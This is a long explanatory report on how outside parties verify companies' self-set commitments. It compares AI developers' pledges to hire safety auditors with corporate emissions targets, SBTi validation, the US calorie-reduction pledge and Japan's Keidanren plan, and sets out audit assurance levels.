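# Third-party verification of AI developers' self-set safety commitments

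## What does it mean for an outside party to verify a company's own safety commitment?

Six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The White House Accord, the voluntary agreement behind the promise, contains no detailed technical standards for the auditors' tests, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

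A self-set commitment is a promise that a company writes itself and that no law requires it to make. In third-party verification, someone outside the company establishes whether it has kept that promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. Much outside testing of AI is evaluation. Testers typically put questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Such a test can show that a model is good at hacking, but it takes more than a test to establish whether the developer kept its promise about models that are good at hacking.

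### From promise to consequence

A verified commitment passes through seven steps. Suppose a cement maker emitted 1,000,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 and wants to emit less.

1. Promise: the company announces that it will emit no more than 600,000 tonnes in 2030.
2. Metric: it will count carbon dioxide from its own kilns and from the electricity it buys. Contractors' emissions stay outside the count, so moving a kiln's work to a contractor would lower the figure and leave the air no cleaner.
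3. Baseline: it will compare 2030 with 2020, which makes the promise a cut of 40%. If 2020 was an unusually busy year, part of that cut would have come about anyway.
4. Measurement: in early 2031 its staff work out the 2030 total from fuel records and meter readings, and arrive at 590,000 tonnes.
5. Outside check: an auditor recalculates the total from the same records, visits some of the plants and looks for kilns that the staff left out.
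6. Disclosure: the company publishes the figure together with the auditor's report, which also lists what the auditor did not examine.
7. Consequence: something follows from the result. A miss might cost the managers their bonuses or raise the interest on a loan.

The auditor can do this job because the company settled the metric and the baseline years earlier. But the AI companies' deadline for hiring an auditor, by Stan's account, comes a month before their deadline for having minimum internal standards in place, which is 31 January 2027. Measurement is also harder for them than for the cement maker. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure that test results will hold in settings that weren't tested.

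The last two steps, disclosing the findings and responding to them, are just as open. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sets out a range of options for a developer that commissions an outside review. The developer can disclose anything from nothing to a detailed report with planned fixes. It can respond to a bad finding by carrying on as before or by holding back releases until it has fixed the problem. In the "minimalist" version, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place, but it need not publish the result and does not delay any releases.

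### Absolute, intensity and competitor-contingent commitments

The cement maker's promise is an absolute target: it states a fixed total, whatever the company's growth or its rivals' conduct. An intensity target states an amount per unit of output instead. The two are connected by a simple product,

total emissions = output × emissions per unit of output,

so an intensity target controls one factor and leaves the other free. Say that in 2020 the company made 1,250,000 tonnes of cement and emitted 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each. By 2030 it has cut that rate by 40%, to 0.48 tonnes, and doubled its output to 2,500,000 tonnes. It has met a 40% intensity target in full. Its total has gone from 1,000,000 to 1,200,000 tonnes, a rise of 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). With output doubled, the rate would have to fall by 50% just to keep the total level, and by 70% to reach the 600,000 tonnes of the absolute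 target.

The same product applies to AI, with tasks in place of cement. Imagine a developer whose systems carry out 10 million tasks a year and fail dangerously once in every 100,000, which gives 100 expected failures. A few years later the systems fail only once in a million tasks, ten times less often, but they carry out 200 million tasks, twenty times as many. Expected failures have doubled, to 200. The developer could truthfully advertise a tenfold gain in safety while the public faced twice as many failures. (The sum treats all failures as equally bad, which they are not, and it assumes that someone can count them.)

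There are two reasonable arguments for intensity targets. Customers choosing between two products care about the risk per use, and a safer producer that takes business from a riskier one lowers the overall risk even as its own total rises. The second argument holds only if the growth displaces something worse. Much use of AI is new activity, and there the total risk matters to the public, even if the risk per use is low.

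A competitor-contingent commitment binds a company only if its rivals take comparable measures. The cement maker might accept its limit of 600,000 tonnes on condition that its two largest rivals accept limits too. If one of them refuses, it can emit 1,200,000 tonnes without breaking its promise. The condition can attach to either an absolute or an intensity target. The outside checker must then also establish what the rivals did, and they may have no duty to open their records. In AI, Homewood and colleagues noted that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors deploy. They saw this as a reason for outside reviews, since a review of one company gives the others evidence about its conduct. Such clauses respond to a real problem, which Brundage and colleagues observed with the cost of audits. When only some companies pay it, the responsible ones are put at a competitive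 disadvantage and the public remains exposed to risks from the least responsible.

### Safety frameworks

AI developers define acceptable risk in safety frameworks, which are their published policies for handling catastrophic risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. For example, a framework might require that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) more strictly and must block such requests before release. The developer tests each new model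 against the threshold and, if the model reaches it, must put the stronger safeguards in place before going further. The threshold determines what the developer must do about a model of a given ability, but it does not limit the total harm that the developer's models may cause.

### What an outsider can check

People use "audit" for at least four different jobs, and a pass in one of them is poor evidence about the others.

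In target validation, a validator checks a company's target against stated criteria when the company sets it. Validators of science-based emissions targets, for instance, check whether the baseline year is representative and whether the pace of the cuts matches what climate science implies. A pass shows that the target meets the criteria, but doesn't indicate whether the company will meet the target. Auditors of sustainability reports state a similar limit. A note by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) on the completion of a new international standard describes an addition to the auditor's report clarifying that the auditor is not assuring the outcome of forward-looking information. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), guidance from the staff of the international board that writes auditing standards, contains model reports cautioning that a company's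 climate plan may rest on assumptions about events "that are not necessarily expected to occur".

Outcome verification happens when the promised result is due. If the cement maker's auditor confirms 590,000 tonnes, that shows the company met its target, but not that the commitment caused the result. Showing that would require knowing what would have happened without the commitment, since a recession or the sale of a plant might have produced the same figure. Rare disasters are also hard to assess this way, because even a company that takes large risks will usually have a clean record. A developer that ran a 10% chance of catastrophe every year would still have a 59% chance of getting through five years without one (0.9^5).

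In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own written policy. Reviewers often begin by breaking the policy into small items that they can mark yes or no. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example for a promise to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The items include whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, whether it reviews the threats every quarter, and whether it holds a meeting about the safety case after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the items and records any deviations.

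A pass shows that the company did what it wrote down, at least where the reviewer looked. Its value depends on what the commitment requires. Anthropic's 2025 framework, quoted in the same paper, had a clause that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so a developer could comply without consulting anyone. The White House Accord has a similar weakness. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, its external auditor tests whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and a weak control could pass that test by working as designed.

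An adequacy review is meant to catch weak controls. The outside reviewer judges whether the policy and its execution keep risk acceptably low, and may conclude that a company followed every rule but that the rules were too weak. Of the four checks, this one comes closest to what the public wants to know, but it also depends most on the reviewer's own judgement. Two competent reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree about how likely a disaster is, or about whether that likelihood is acceptable. A pass shows that a particular reviewer, with a particular degree of access, found the risk tolerable at the time.

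### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also distinguish between assurance levels, which describe how much confidence a conclusion is meant to give. The level depends on the depth of the work behind the conclusion. The accounting profession recognises two levels, limited and reasonable, neither of which provides certainty.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), its edition of the new international standard for checking sustainability reports, defines reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the report is free of important misstatements. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk, does less work and reports only whether anything turned up that suggests the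 company's report is wrong. For example, to understand a company's internal controls, an auditor giving limited assurance may rely on asking people about them, while one giving reasonable assurance must also use other procedures.

The IAASB's model for a limited-assurance report has the auditor write that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest unfair presentation, and then add that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. A hurried reader can easily mistake the double negative for confirmation that the presentation is fair. Limited assurance also covers a wide range. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* describes it as running from just above the point where the reader's gain in confidence is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, whose workload resembles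 that of a financial audit. Because the range is wide, a limited-assurance report has to summarise what the auditor did.

Brundage and colleagues proposed a finer scale for AI developers. Its four levels are defined largely by the errors and deceptions an auditor could still miss. In the table below, a training run is the computation that produces a model.

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
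|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; favourable test results picked out from the rest; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
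| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

They recommended level 1 as the starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. They loosely estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and some professions would not call this an audit.

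Assurance level is separate from scope, so an auditor can be highly confident about a narrow question. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai warned that if major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system, and that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and so has an interest in stricter rules.

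The Malaysian Institute of Accountants has published a standard for auditing sustainability reports that requires an auditor to first consider whether the subject can be measured or evaluated consistently against criteria, and whether those criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The company may write the criteria itself, and they need not be numerical. If these conditions are not met and the company cannot correct that, the auditor must refuse the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Because the standard covers only sustainability reports, it does not prevent an AI developer's auditor from accepting work that fails these conditions.

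## Do companies meet the absolute emissions targets they set themselves?

Greenhouse gas emissions are easier to audit than almost anything else a company might promise to limit, because companies count them in tonnes under shared accounting rules. But it is hard to tell how often companies meet the emissions targets they set themselves, because many never report the outcome. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 633 (60.8%) reported meeting their target, 88 (8.5%) reported missing it, and 320 (30.7%) dropped it from their reports without giving a result.

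### How 320 targets disappeared

The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies every year about their emissions and targets. Jiang and colleagues kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company controls, such as the cement maker's kilns, and scope 2 emissions come from producing the energy it buys. Jiang and colleagues left out scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, which companies control less and find harder to measure. The sample included both absolute and intensity targets, and the average target was a 24% cut.

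Jiang and colleagues relied on the companies' own reports to code each target. They counted a target as achieved if the company's last entry for it showed 100% progress or the status "achieved". They counted it as failed if the company still listed it in the 2021 survey, which covers the 2020 financial year, but had not reached 100%. They counted it as disappeared if the company had stopped listing it before that survey without reaching 100%. They excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP, since a merger or some other business event probably explained their silence. They also put a company in the "disappeared" group only if it had no other 2020 target that it had achieved or failed, so the count of 320 leaves out some abandoned targets.

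Some companies seem to have replaced their disappeared target with a more ambitious one for a later year, while others may have quietly removed a target they expected to miss. The 320 companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as the companies that succeeded, though they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues used published emissions to check the disappeared targets that were absolute, and found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed them. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

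How well companies did therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about those that reported no result. Among the 721 that reported one, 88% met their targets. If 63.2% of the 320 companies that disappeared fell short, about 200 more companies missed their targets. That would bring the failures to about 28% of the whole sample, more than three times the share that reported missing them. This estimate assumes that companies with intensity targets failed at the same rate as the others, which may be wrong. Most companies would still have met their targets, but it's less clear how much credit they deserve. They chose the targets and reported the results themselves, and in 2020 the pandemic cut output in many industries, which made absolute targets easier to meet.

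In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price, a smaller share of companies reported meeting their targets, because more targets disappeared there. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. They also acknowledge that reported successes may be less reliable in countries without such laws. In the energy sector, only two companies reported missing their target, while about 39% let theirs disappear.

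### What a missed target cost

The failures got little publicity. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". All twelve companies that issued a press release about their result had met their targets. The media covered none of the targets that disappeared and only three of the 88 failures (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), each of which the company had admitted in its own report.

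Jiang and colleagues found little evidence that investors, the media or rating agencies penalized companies for missing their targets. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly in the three days around the release of the CDP data, the company's sustainability report or a news story. The researchers also compared how companies that missed their targets and companies that met them fared in 2021 relative to earlier years. Those that missed did not have significantly worse media sentiment or environmental ratings, and their shareholders did not file significantly more environmental proposals. Earlier news of slow progress, unusually ambitious targets and COVID-19 did not explain the lack of a response. However, companies that missed unambitious targets got lower environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI.

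A sample of 88 failures could be too small to detect a small penalty, and the failures that made headlines suggest that publicity may matter. From the day before the news story to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence. The press learned of the failures from the companies' own disclosures, so Jiang and colleagues suggest that any punishment may fall on the companies that were honest.

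Media sentiment and the environmental scores from two rating agencies rose significantly after companies announced their 2020 targets, although share prices did not react. The media covered the announcements of 89 companies but the outcomes of only 51, so a company could benefit from announcing a target and face little risk if it missed it. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that some of them had noticed how little anyone checked the outcomes.

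### How the Science Based Targets initiative validates a target

A company can report any target it likes to CDP. For outside approval, it can go to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity whose partners include CDP, the UN Global Compact and the conservation group WWF. SBTi writes criteria for climate targets, and validators, including its subsidiary, check companies' targets against them. More than 11,600 companies had validated targets by August 2026, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026).

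The current version of its corporate standard, 2.0, came out in June 2026 after two public consultations. SBTi's Technical Council approved it and its trustees adopted it, as SBTi's *Main Changes Document Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) relates. It takes effect at the end of January 2027, and companies may go on submitting targets under the old version, 1.3.1, for a year after that. The main differences are these:

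| Rule | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | A historical year | Normally the most recent year with full data, reset for each new target |
| Coverage of scopes 1 and 2 | One combined target | Separate targets, each covering 100% of emissions |
| Coverage of scope 3 | A fixed percentage of the total | Every category that makes up at least 5% of the total, with some exclusions |
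| Review | Every five years | A new target every five years |
| Outside assurance of the data | Recommended for progress reports | Compulsory for larger companies |
| Assessment when the target ends | None beyond yearly progress reports | Compulsory |

The larger companies are those with at least 1,000 employees or a turnover of at least €450 million, along with many medium-sized companies in rich countries. Smaller ones don't have to set a scope 3 target. Companies that produce oil, gas or coal generally can't have targets validated until SBTi finishes its methods for them.

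SBTi also sets a minimum yearly cut. In an April appendix to version 1.3.1, SBTi (2026) gave a formula that starts from the time remaining:

yearly cut = share of emissions to eliminate ÷ years left until the net-zero date

A company must cut its scope 1 emissions by 90% by 2050. Starting from 2025, that is 90% ÷ 25 = 3.6% of base-year emissions a year. But the general minimum is 4.2% a year, so the company must promise a 21% cut by 2030. For purchased energy, the formula uses a 100% cut by 2040, or 6.7% a year. Some scope 3 targets have a lower minimum of 2.5% a year. The cement maker's promise of 40% over ten years, or 4% a year, would narrowly miss the general minimum.

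The previous formula required much steeper annual cuts from companies that started late. A company with a 2025 base year had to cut emissions by 8.4% a year, and one with a 2026 base year by 10.5%, so that either would reach a 42% cut by 2030. SBTi dropped this formula because the rates far exceeded what was technically feasible or what net zero by 2050 required. SBTi's *Continuing Use of Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1* (2026) describes the gentler method as brought forward from version 2.0. Its drawback is that a company whose emissions grew for years can now start from the higher level without having to make extra cuts for the delay.

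The recalculation rule also stops a company from counting the sale of a large plant as a cut in emissions. If the cement maker sells a plant that emitted 100,000 of its 1,000,000 tonnes, its total falls by 10%, even though the plant emits as much as before under its new owner. Under the criteria SBTi (2026) published for version 2.0, the company must recalculate its base-year emissions whenever such changes alter the total for any scope by 5% or more. The base becomes 900,000 tonnes, so a 40% cut now means reaching 540,000 tonnes instead of 600,000. Validators then check whether the target still meets the standard.

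A validated target does not have to be absolute. For scope 1, companies in some sectors may choose an intensity target, and others may commit to a schedule for retiring or converting polluting equipment. Companies that choose either option must publish a plan when they submit the target, and the larger ones must also set a long-term target. For scope 3, a company can promise that a growing share of its suppliers or customers will be moving towards net zero, without promising a total for its emissions.

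### What happens when a validated target ends

Until now, SBTi has not formally assessed whether companies met their targets. Its five-year review checks whether a target still fits the criteria but does not evaluate progress, according to ESG Post's *SBTi issues guidance for mandatory five-year climate target reviews*. Version 2.0 adds an assessment at the end of each target. The company must publish its final-year emissions in all three scopes, the change since the base year, the result for each target, and the obstacles it faced. A validator assesses this within 12 months of the target's end, and SBTi displays the relevant information on its public dashboard. A company that stays in the scheme can no longer do what the 320 companies did and let a target lapse without reporting the result.

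Companies remain responsible for their own emissions data. Neither SBTi nor its validators check it, according to SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026). Larger companies must choose and hire an accredited third party to provide at least limited assurance, the weaker of the two levels, once for the base year and again for the data behind the final result.

SBTi also doesn't yet require companies to make a minimum amount of progress toward their targets. It now says companies pursue them on a "best efforts" basis, because technology, suppliers and government policy are partly outside their control. A company that misses its target can stay in the scheme if it reports its progress and obstacles. SBTi intends to introduce minimum progress criteria, but they won't apply until the end of the first cycle under version 2.0, which means the early 2030s for a company that sets a full five-year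 target in 2027. Companies can still leave, since the scheme is voluntary.

### Do companies with validated targets emit less?

Companies that seek validation differ from those that don't. They may already have cleaner operations, or managers who would have cut emissions anyway. Nobody can observe what these companies would have done without the target, so researchers compare them with similar companies, and the accuracy of the result depends on how similar those companies are.

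*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) reviews 20 studies that used SBTi data and reached conflicting findings. Gehrke and colleagues, using data for 2015 to 2022, found that companies with science-based targets had 4% to 15% lower emissions. Romito and colleagues compared 254 participants from 2015 to 2017 with similar companies outside the scheme and also found that participants had lower emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk studied 455 companies from 2015 to 2019 and found that emissions fell only slightly after companies made a commitment, and that the companies that committed had tended to have lower emissions already.

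Berg and colleagues got a different result using data on 616 companies from 2016 to 2021. After accounting for whether a company had obtained outside assurance, they found no evidence that companies with SBTi targets went on to reduce their emissions. Companies that obtained assurance reduced their carbon intensity by 3.3%, which doesn't mean their total emissions fell. The result doesn't establish that checking the numbers matters more than approving the target, because the selection problem applies here as well. A company may buy assurance because it already manages its emissions carefully.

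One study in Kaspereit's review, by Freiberg and colleagues, compared science-based targets with other targets at the same company rather than across companies. When companies adopted the science-based standard, they set harder targets, invested more in projects to cut carbon, and expected larger savings from those projects. This is decent evidence that validation changes what companies promise, but the study measured expected savings. Giesekam and colleagues looked at actual progress as of 2020 and found that most targets were on track, although just under half of companies were behind on at least one.

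Missing dropouts can also bias studies of the scheme. Until February 2023, SBTi deleted companies from its public list if they missed its deadline for submitting a target, so copies downloaded later contained mainly the companies that had stayed. Kaspereit estimates that up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years could be missing from such a sample. If the dropouts cut their emissions less than the rest, the sample makes the scheme look better than it was. Kaspereit rebuilt the list from monthly copies in an internet archive, covering September 2015 to September 2024, and matched 8,298 companies to financial data. The studies by Romito's and Berg's teams relied on a single copy of the list and so are subject to this bias, while Bolton and Kacperczyk used archived copies.

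Pressure from lenders has not clearly worked either. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don’t match the numbers* describes Kacperczyk's research on 22 global banks that joined SBTi. The research found that after the banks joined, their high-emission borrowers got less credit and reduced their debt and investment, but the effect on the environment was negligible.

### Certificates and moving base years

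A tonne of carbon dioxide is a well-defined unit, but a company can report fewer tonnes from the electricity it buys without emitting less. No company can trace its electricity to a particular power station, so accountants count the emissions in one of two ways. The location-based method multiplies the company's consumption by the average emissions of its local grid. The market-based method lets the company count its electricity as clean if it holds renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents a unit of renewable electricity that a generator fed into a grid, and companies can buy certificates separately from the power.

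Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based total is 40,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 100,000 megawatt-hours from a wind farm that has been running for ten years, its market-based total drops to zero, but the wind farm generates no more than before and the grid emits just as much. Certificates lower emissions only if a clean plant would not have been built or kept open without the money from them.

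Bjørn, Lloyd, Brander and Matthews concluded in a 2022 paper that renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets. Jiang and colleagues cite the paper among works that question whether corporate targets are credible. A company could meet a market-based target in full by buying certificates, and an auditor who checked them would find no error in the calculation.

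SBTi tightened the accounting in version 2.0 of its criteria. Companies must base scope 2 emissions targets on the location-based total and report certificates separately, and they may claim an emissions reduction only if their physical total has changed. The certificates must generally come from generators that opened or were re-powered in the past 15 years, in a region from which the electricity could reach the company. The ten-year-old wind farm would still pass the age test. Companies that buy certificates through a programme must choose one that demonstrably helps to decarbonise the system, but SBTi has yet to write the detailed guidance. Most companies can avoid an emissions target for electricity by promising a rising share of low-carbon electricity, and certificates count towards that share.

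Companies can also use certificates for electricity generated at a different time of day from when they use power. A factory that runs all night, for example, can match its yearly consumption with certificates from solar panels. Version 2.0 requires larger companies to report how much of their electricity they matched hour by hour wherever they use a lot of it, but sets no minimum. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) calls this a missed opportunity to speed up demand for cleaner grids, but acknowledges that SBTi's optional recognition for hourly matching sends a useful signal.

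In an October 2025 opinion article, writers for NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation, argued that SBTi's validation system rewards ambition over action and doesn't separate leaders from laggards. They pointed to the fast-fashion company Shein, whose targets SBTi validated in May 2025. Its 2030 target allows emissions to more than double from their 2021 level. A target can promise a cut from one year's emissions and still allow a large rise from an earlier year's. For example, a company whose emissions had tripled since 2021 could promise to cut them by 25% from the new level and still end up at 2.25 times the 2021 figure. H&M holds the same kind of validation, though it has backed its target with a commitment to 100% renewable electricity across its supply chain.

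Version 2.0 addresses some of this criticism. One objection was that companies did not need to disclose detailed plans when they announced a target, and larger companies will now have to publish a transition plan within 15 months of validation. SBTi went against the criticism on base years, arguing that the most recent year best reflects a company's present structure and emissions, and that its methods set ambition from current emissions anyway. That is sensible for deciding what a company can do next, but it doesn't let readers distinguish a company that has been cutting emissions for a decade from one whose emissions have only just stopped growing. NewClimate Institute warned that the flexibility in the final standard might prevent validations from distinguishing ambitious targets from those that meet only the basic requirements.

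### Commitments that lapsed

A company can get onto SBTi's public list before it has a target. It commits to setting one and then has 24 months to submit it. In March 2024 SBTi changed the status of 239 companies to "commitment removed" because they had not submitted net-zero targets in time. That was 41% of the 590 companies that had made such pledges, according to Bloomberg's *CO2 Watchdog Delists Net Zero Pledges of More Than 200 Companies*. Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024) lists Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart among them.

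These companies had missed a paperwork deadline, not an emissions target. Nearly 60% of them still had near-term targets, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. About half of the companies that answered an SBTi survey named scope 3 as a main obstacle to setting a net-zero target, according to The Fashion Law's *Companies & Their Net-Zero Commitments*. Some had a better reason for missing the deadline, because they had made commitments before SBTi published its net-zero guidance, according to BSR's *1.5°C Targets*, which counts 284 removals instead of 239. By June 2025, the number of companies with removed commitments had reached 556, according to an SBTi presentation (2025).

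The removals got more press than any of the 320 disappeared targets, probably because SBTi published the companies' names and many were famous. It's harder to find evidence that the removals harmed the companies. Microsoft wrote in *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that the removal "in no way impacts" its pursuit of its climate goals. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* (2025) found that only 17 of the 239 companies had since had a net-zero target validated. Some had turned to other schemes. Carrefour had its interim targets validated under a method that the French government first developed. Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever had signed the Climate Pledge, which allows more use of carbon offsets than SBTi does.

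The publicity did not deter other companies either. An SBTi spokesperson told Trellis that net-zero submissions more than doubled in 2024 and had grown by nearly 30% so far in 2025. Kaspereit observed in a review that research has concentrated on why companies join, so it is unclear whether the removed companies lost value in the stock market. One study in the review found that companies committed to SBTi earned higher stock returns than their peers, but another found little evidence that SBTi verification had raised the share prices of large American companies, so the removed companies may have had little to lose.

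## What happened when industries pledged other measurable totals?

In three other large voluntary schemes, companies promised to sell fewer calories, limit their carbon dioxide emissions or release fewer toxic chemicals. Each group met its collective target, two of them early. Showing that the pledges had caused the results proved much harder.

### The calorie pledge

In May 2010, sixteen large American food and drink makers, including Coca-Cola, Kraft, Nestlé USA and PepsiCo, promised that together they would sell 1 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer in 2015. Their industry body, the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation, signed an agreement with a nonprofit that grew out of Michelle Obama's Let's Move campaign, according to the review *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*. The target was an absolute total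 for the whole group, so one company could sell more calories if the others made up for it.

Slining, Ng and Popkin (2012), in *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet*, explained the public health rationale for the figure of 1.5 trillion calories a year. The companies supplied about a quarter of the calories Americans consumed, so they took on the same share of the cut needed to prevent excessive weight gain. But their cut was only about 14 calories a day for each American, or 2.2% of the calories the companies sold in 2007.

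The same three researchers, from the University of North Carolina, evaluated the pledge. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the work, and a committee of outside scholars advised on it. The researchers used no confidential company data, so any other group could get the same figures and repeat the analysis. They started with store scanner records from the market research firm Nielsen, which show weekly unit sales of each barcode at participating shops. They matched the barcodes to the calorie counts on nutrition labels, which covered 97% of the volume sold in 2007. They then sorted the products by manufacturer, and the companies confirmed which products were theirs. The scanner records left out Walmart, warehouse clubs and small shops, so the researchers estimated those sales from a panel of more than 50,000 households that scan their own groceries.

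*The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (Ng, Slining and Popkin, 2014) reported that the companies sold about 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, a cut of 10.6%. That was more than six times the interim goal and four times the final goal, set for 2015. Sales of the companies' brands fell by 78 calories per person per day, while sales of other national brands fell by 11. The companies also met the 2015 goal, according to *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation's Marketplace Pledge*, a summary by the evaluators' own research group, the Global Food Research Program.

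Even with good data, the baseline was uncertain. In 2012, Slining's team estimated the companies' 2007 sales at 67.3 trillion calories, but the final evaluation put them at 60.4 trillion, according to Food Politics' *The food industry's trillion calorie reduction challenge evaluated* (2014). The revision was more than four times the size of the pledged cut. An auditor who subtracted 2012 sales from the earlier baseline would have credited the companies with a cut of 13.3 trillion calories, about twice the correct figure.

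In a companion paper, *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, Ng and Popkin (2014) estimated what households with children would have bought without the pledge. They projected the 2000–2007 trend in these households' purchases forward to 2012, adjusted for the recession, food prices and population changes, then compared the projection with actual purchases.

Calorie purchases were already falling before the pledge. Afterwards, purchases from the sixteen companies fell by less than the earlier trend predicted. Had that trend continued, these households would have bought 42 fewer calories per person per day in 2012 than they did, a difference three times the size of the whole pledged reduction. Purchases from companies that had made no pledge fell by more than predicted.

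The pledge may still have had an effect, since the earlier trend might have slowed anyway once companies had made the easiest changes. Ng and Popkin also counted 2008 and 2009 as part of the period after the pledge, although the companies didn't sign it until 2010. But their results give no reason to think that the pledge sped up the decline. Partnership for Healthier America, the nonprofit that signed the agreement, nevertheless says in *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation* that the companies removed 6.4 trillion calories from products. The evaluators had measured a fall in sales, which can also happen because customers buy less.

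Walmart's food pledges followed a similar pattern. In January 2012 it committed to cutting sodium by 25% and added sugar by 10% in certain packaged foods. By December 2015 it had cut sodium by 18% and sugar by more than 10%, according to *Partnership for a Healthier America*, a paper about the nonprofit. The North Carolina researchers examined purchases up to 2013 and found that Walmart's packaged foods had become healthier since 2000. However, the improvement after its healthy food initiative was no greater than the earlier trend would have produced, so Global Food Research Program does not attribute the improvement to the initiative.

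### Japan's Keidanren plan

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, launched its Voluntary Action Plan in 1997, shortly before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gases. The plan's collective goal was to hold industry's carbon dioxide emissions at the 1990 level by 2010. Kiko Network, a Japanese environmental group critical of the plan, wrote in its *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* that the industries made no commitment to the government to meet that goal.

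Each industry wrote its own target. It could choose to limit its total emissions, its total energy use, or either of these per unit of output, as Komiyama (2015), in *Japanese Industries' Voluntary approaches*, an official at the economy ministry, described. By 2012, 114 business associations had joined. Akimoto, Tokushige and colleagues (2015), in *Overview of the Voluntary Action Plan in Japan and Quantitative Analyses*, reported that 84 of them (74%) met their targets:

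| Type of target | Associations | Met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CO2 emissions | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| Total energy use | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| CO2 per unit of output | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Energy per unit of output | 42 | 31 | 11 |

Associations with absolute targets succeeded about as often as those with intensity targets (74% and 73%), but the economy affected the two groups in opposite ways. Suppose a factory uses 40 units of energy just to keep running and another 60 to make 100 tonnes of goods. If a recession cuts production to 70 tonnes and the factory is run as carefully as before, it will use 40 + 42 = 82 units. Its total energy use will fall by 18%, but its energy use per tonne will rise by 17%.

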